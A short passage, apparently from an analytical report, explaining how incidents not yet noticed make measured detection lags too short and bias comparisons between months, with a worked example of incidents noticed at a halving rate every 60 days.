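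Incidents that nobody has noticed are missing from the data, so the measured lags are too short. Their absence also distorts comparisons between months. Suppose half of all incidents are noticed within 60 days, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on. A table drawn up in mid-December would then lack about an eighth of the incidents from mid-June and about 70 per cent of those from mid-November. If few autumn incidents are known by the end of the year, the pauses and the new monitoring may have worked, but a delay of the length measured here would also produce a low count.
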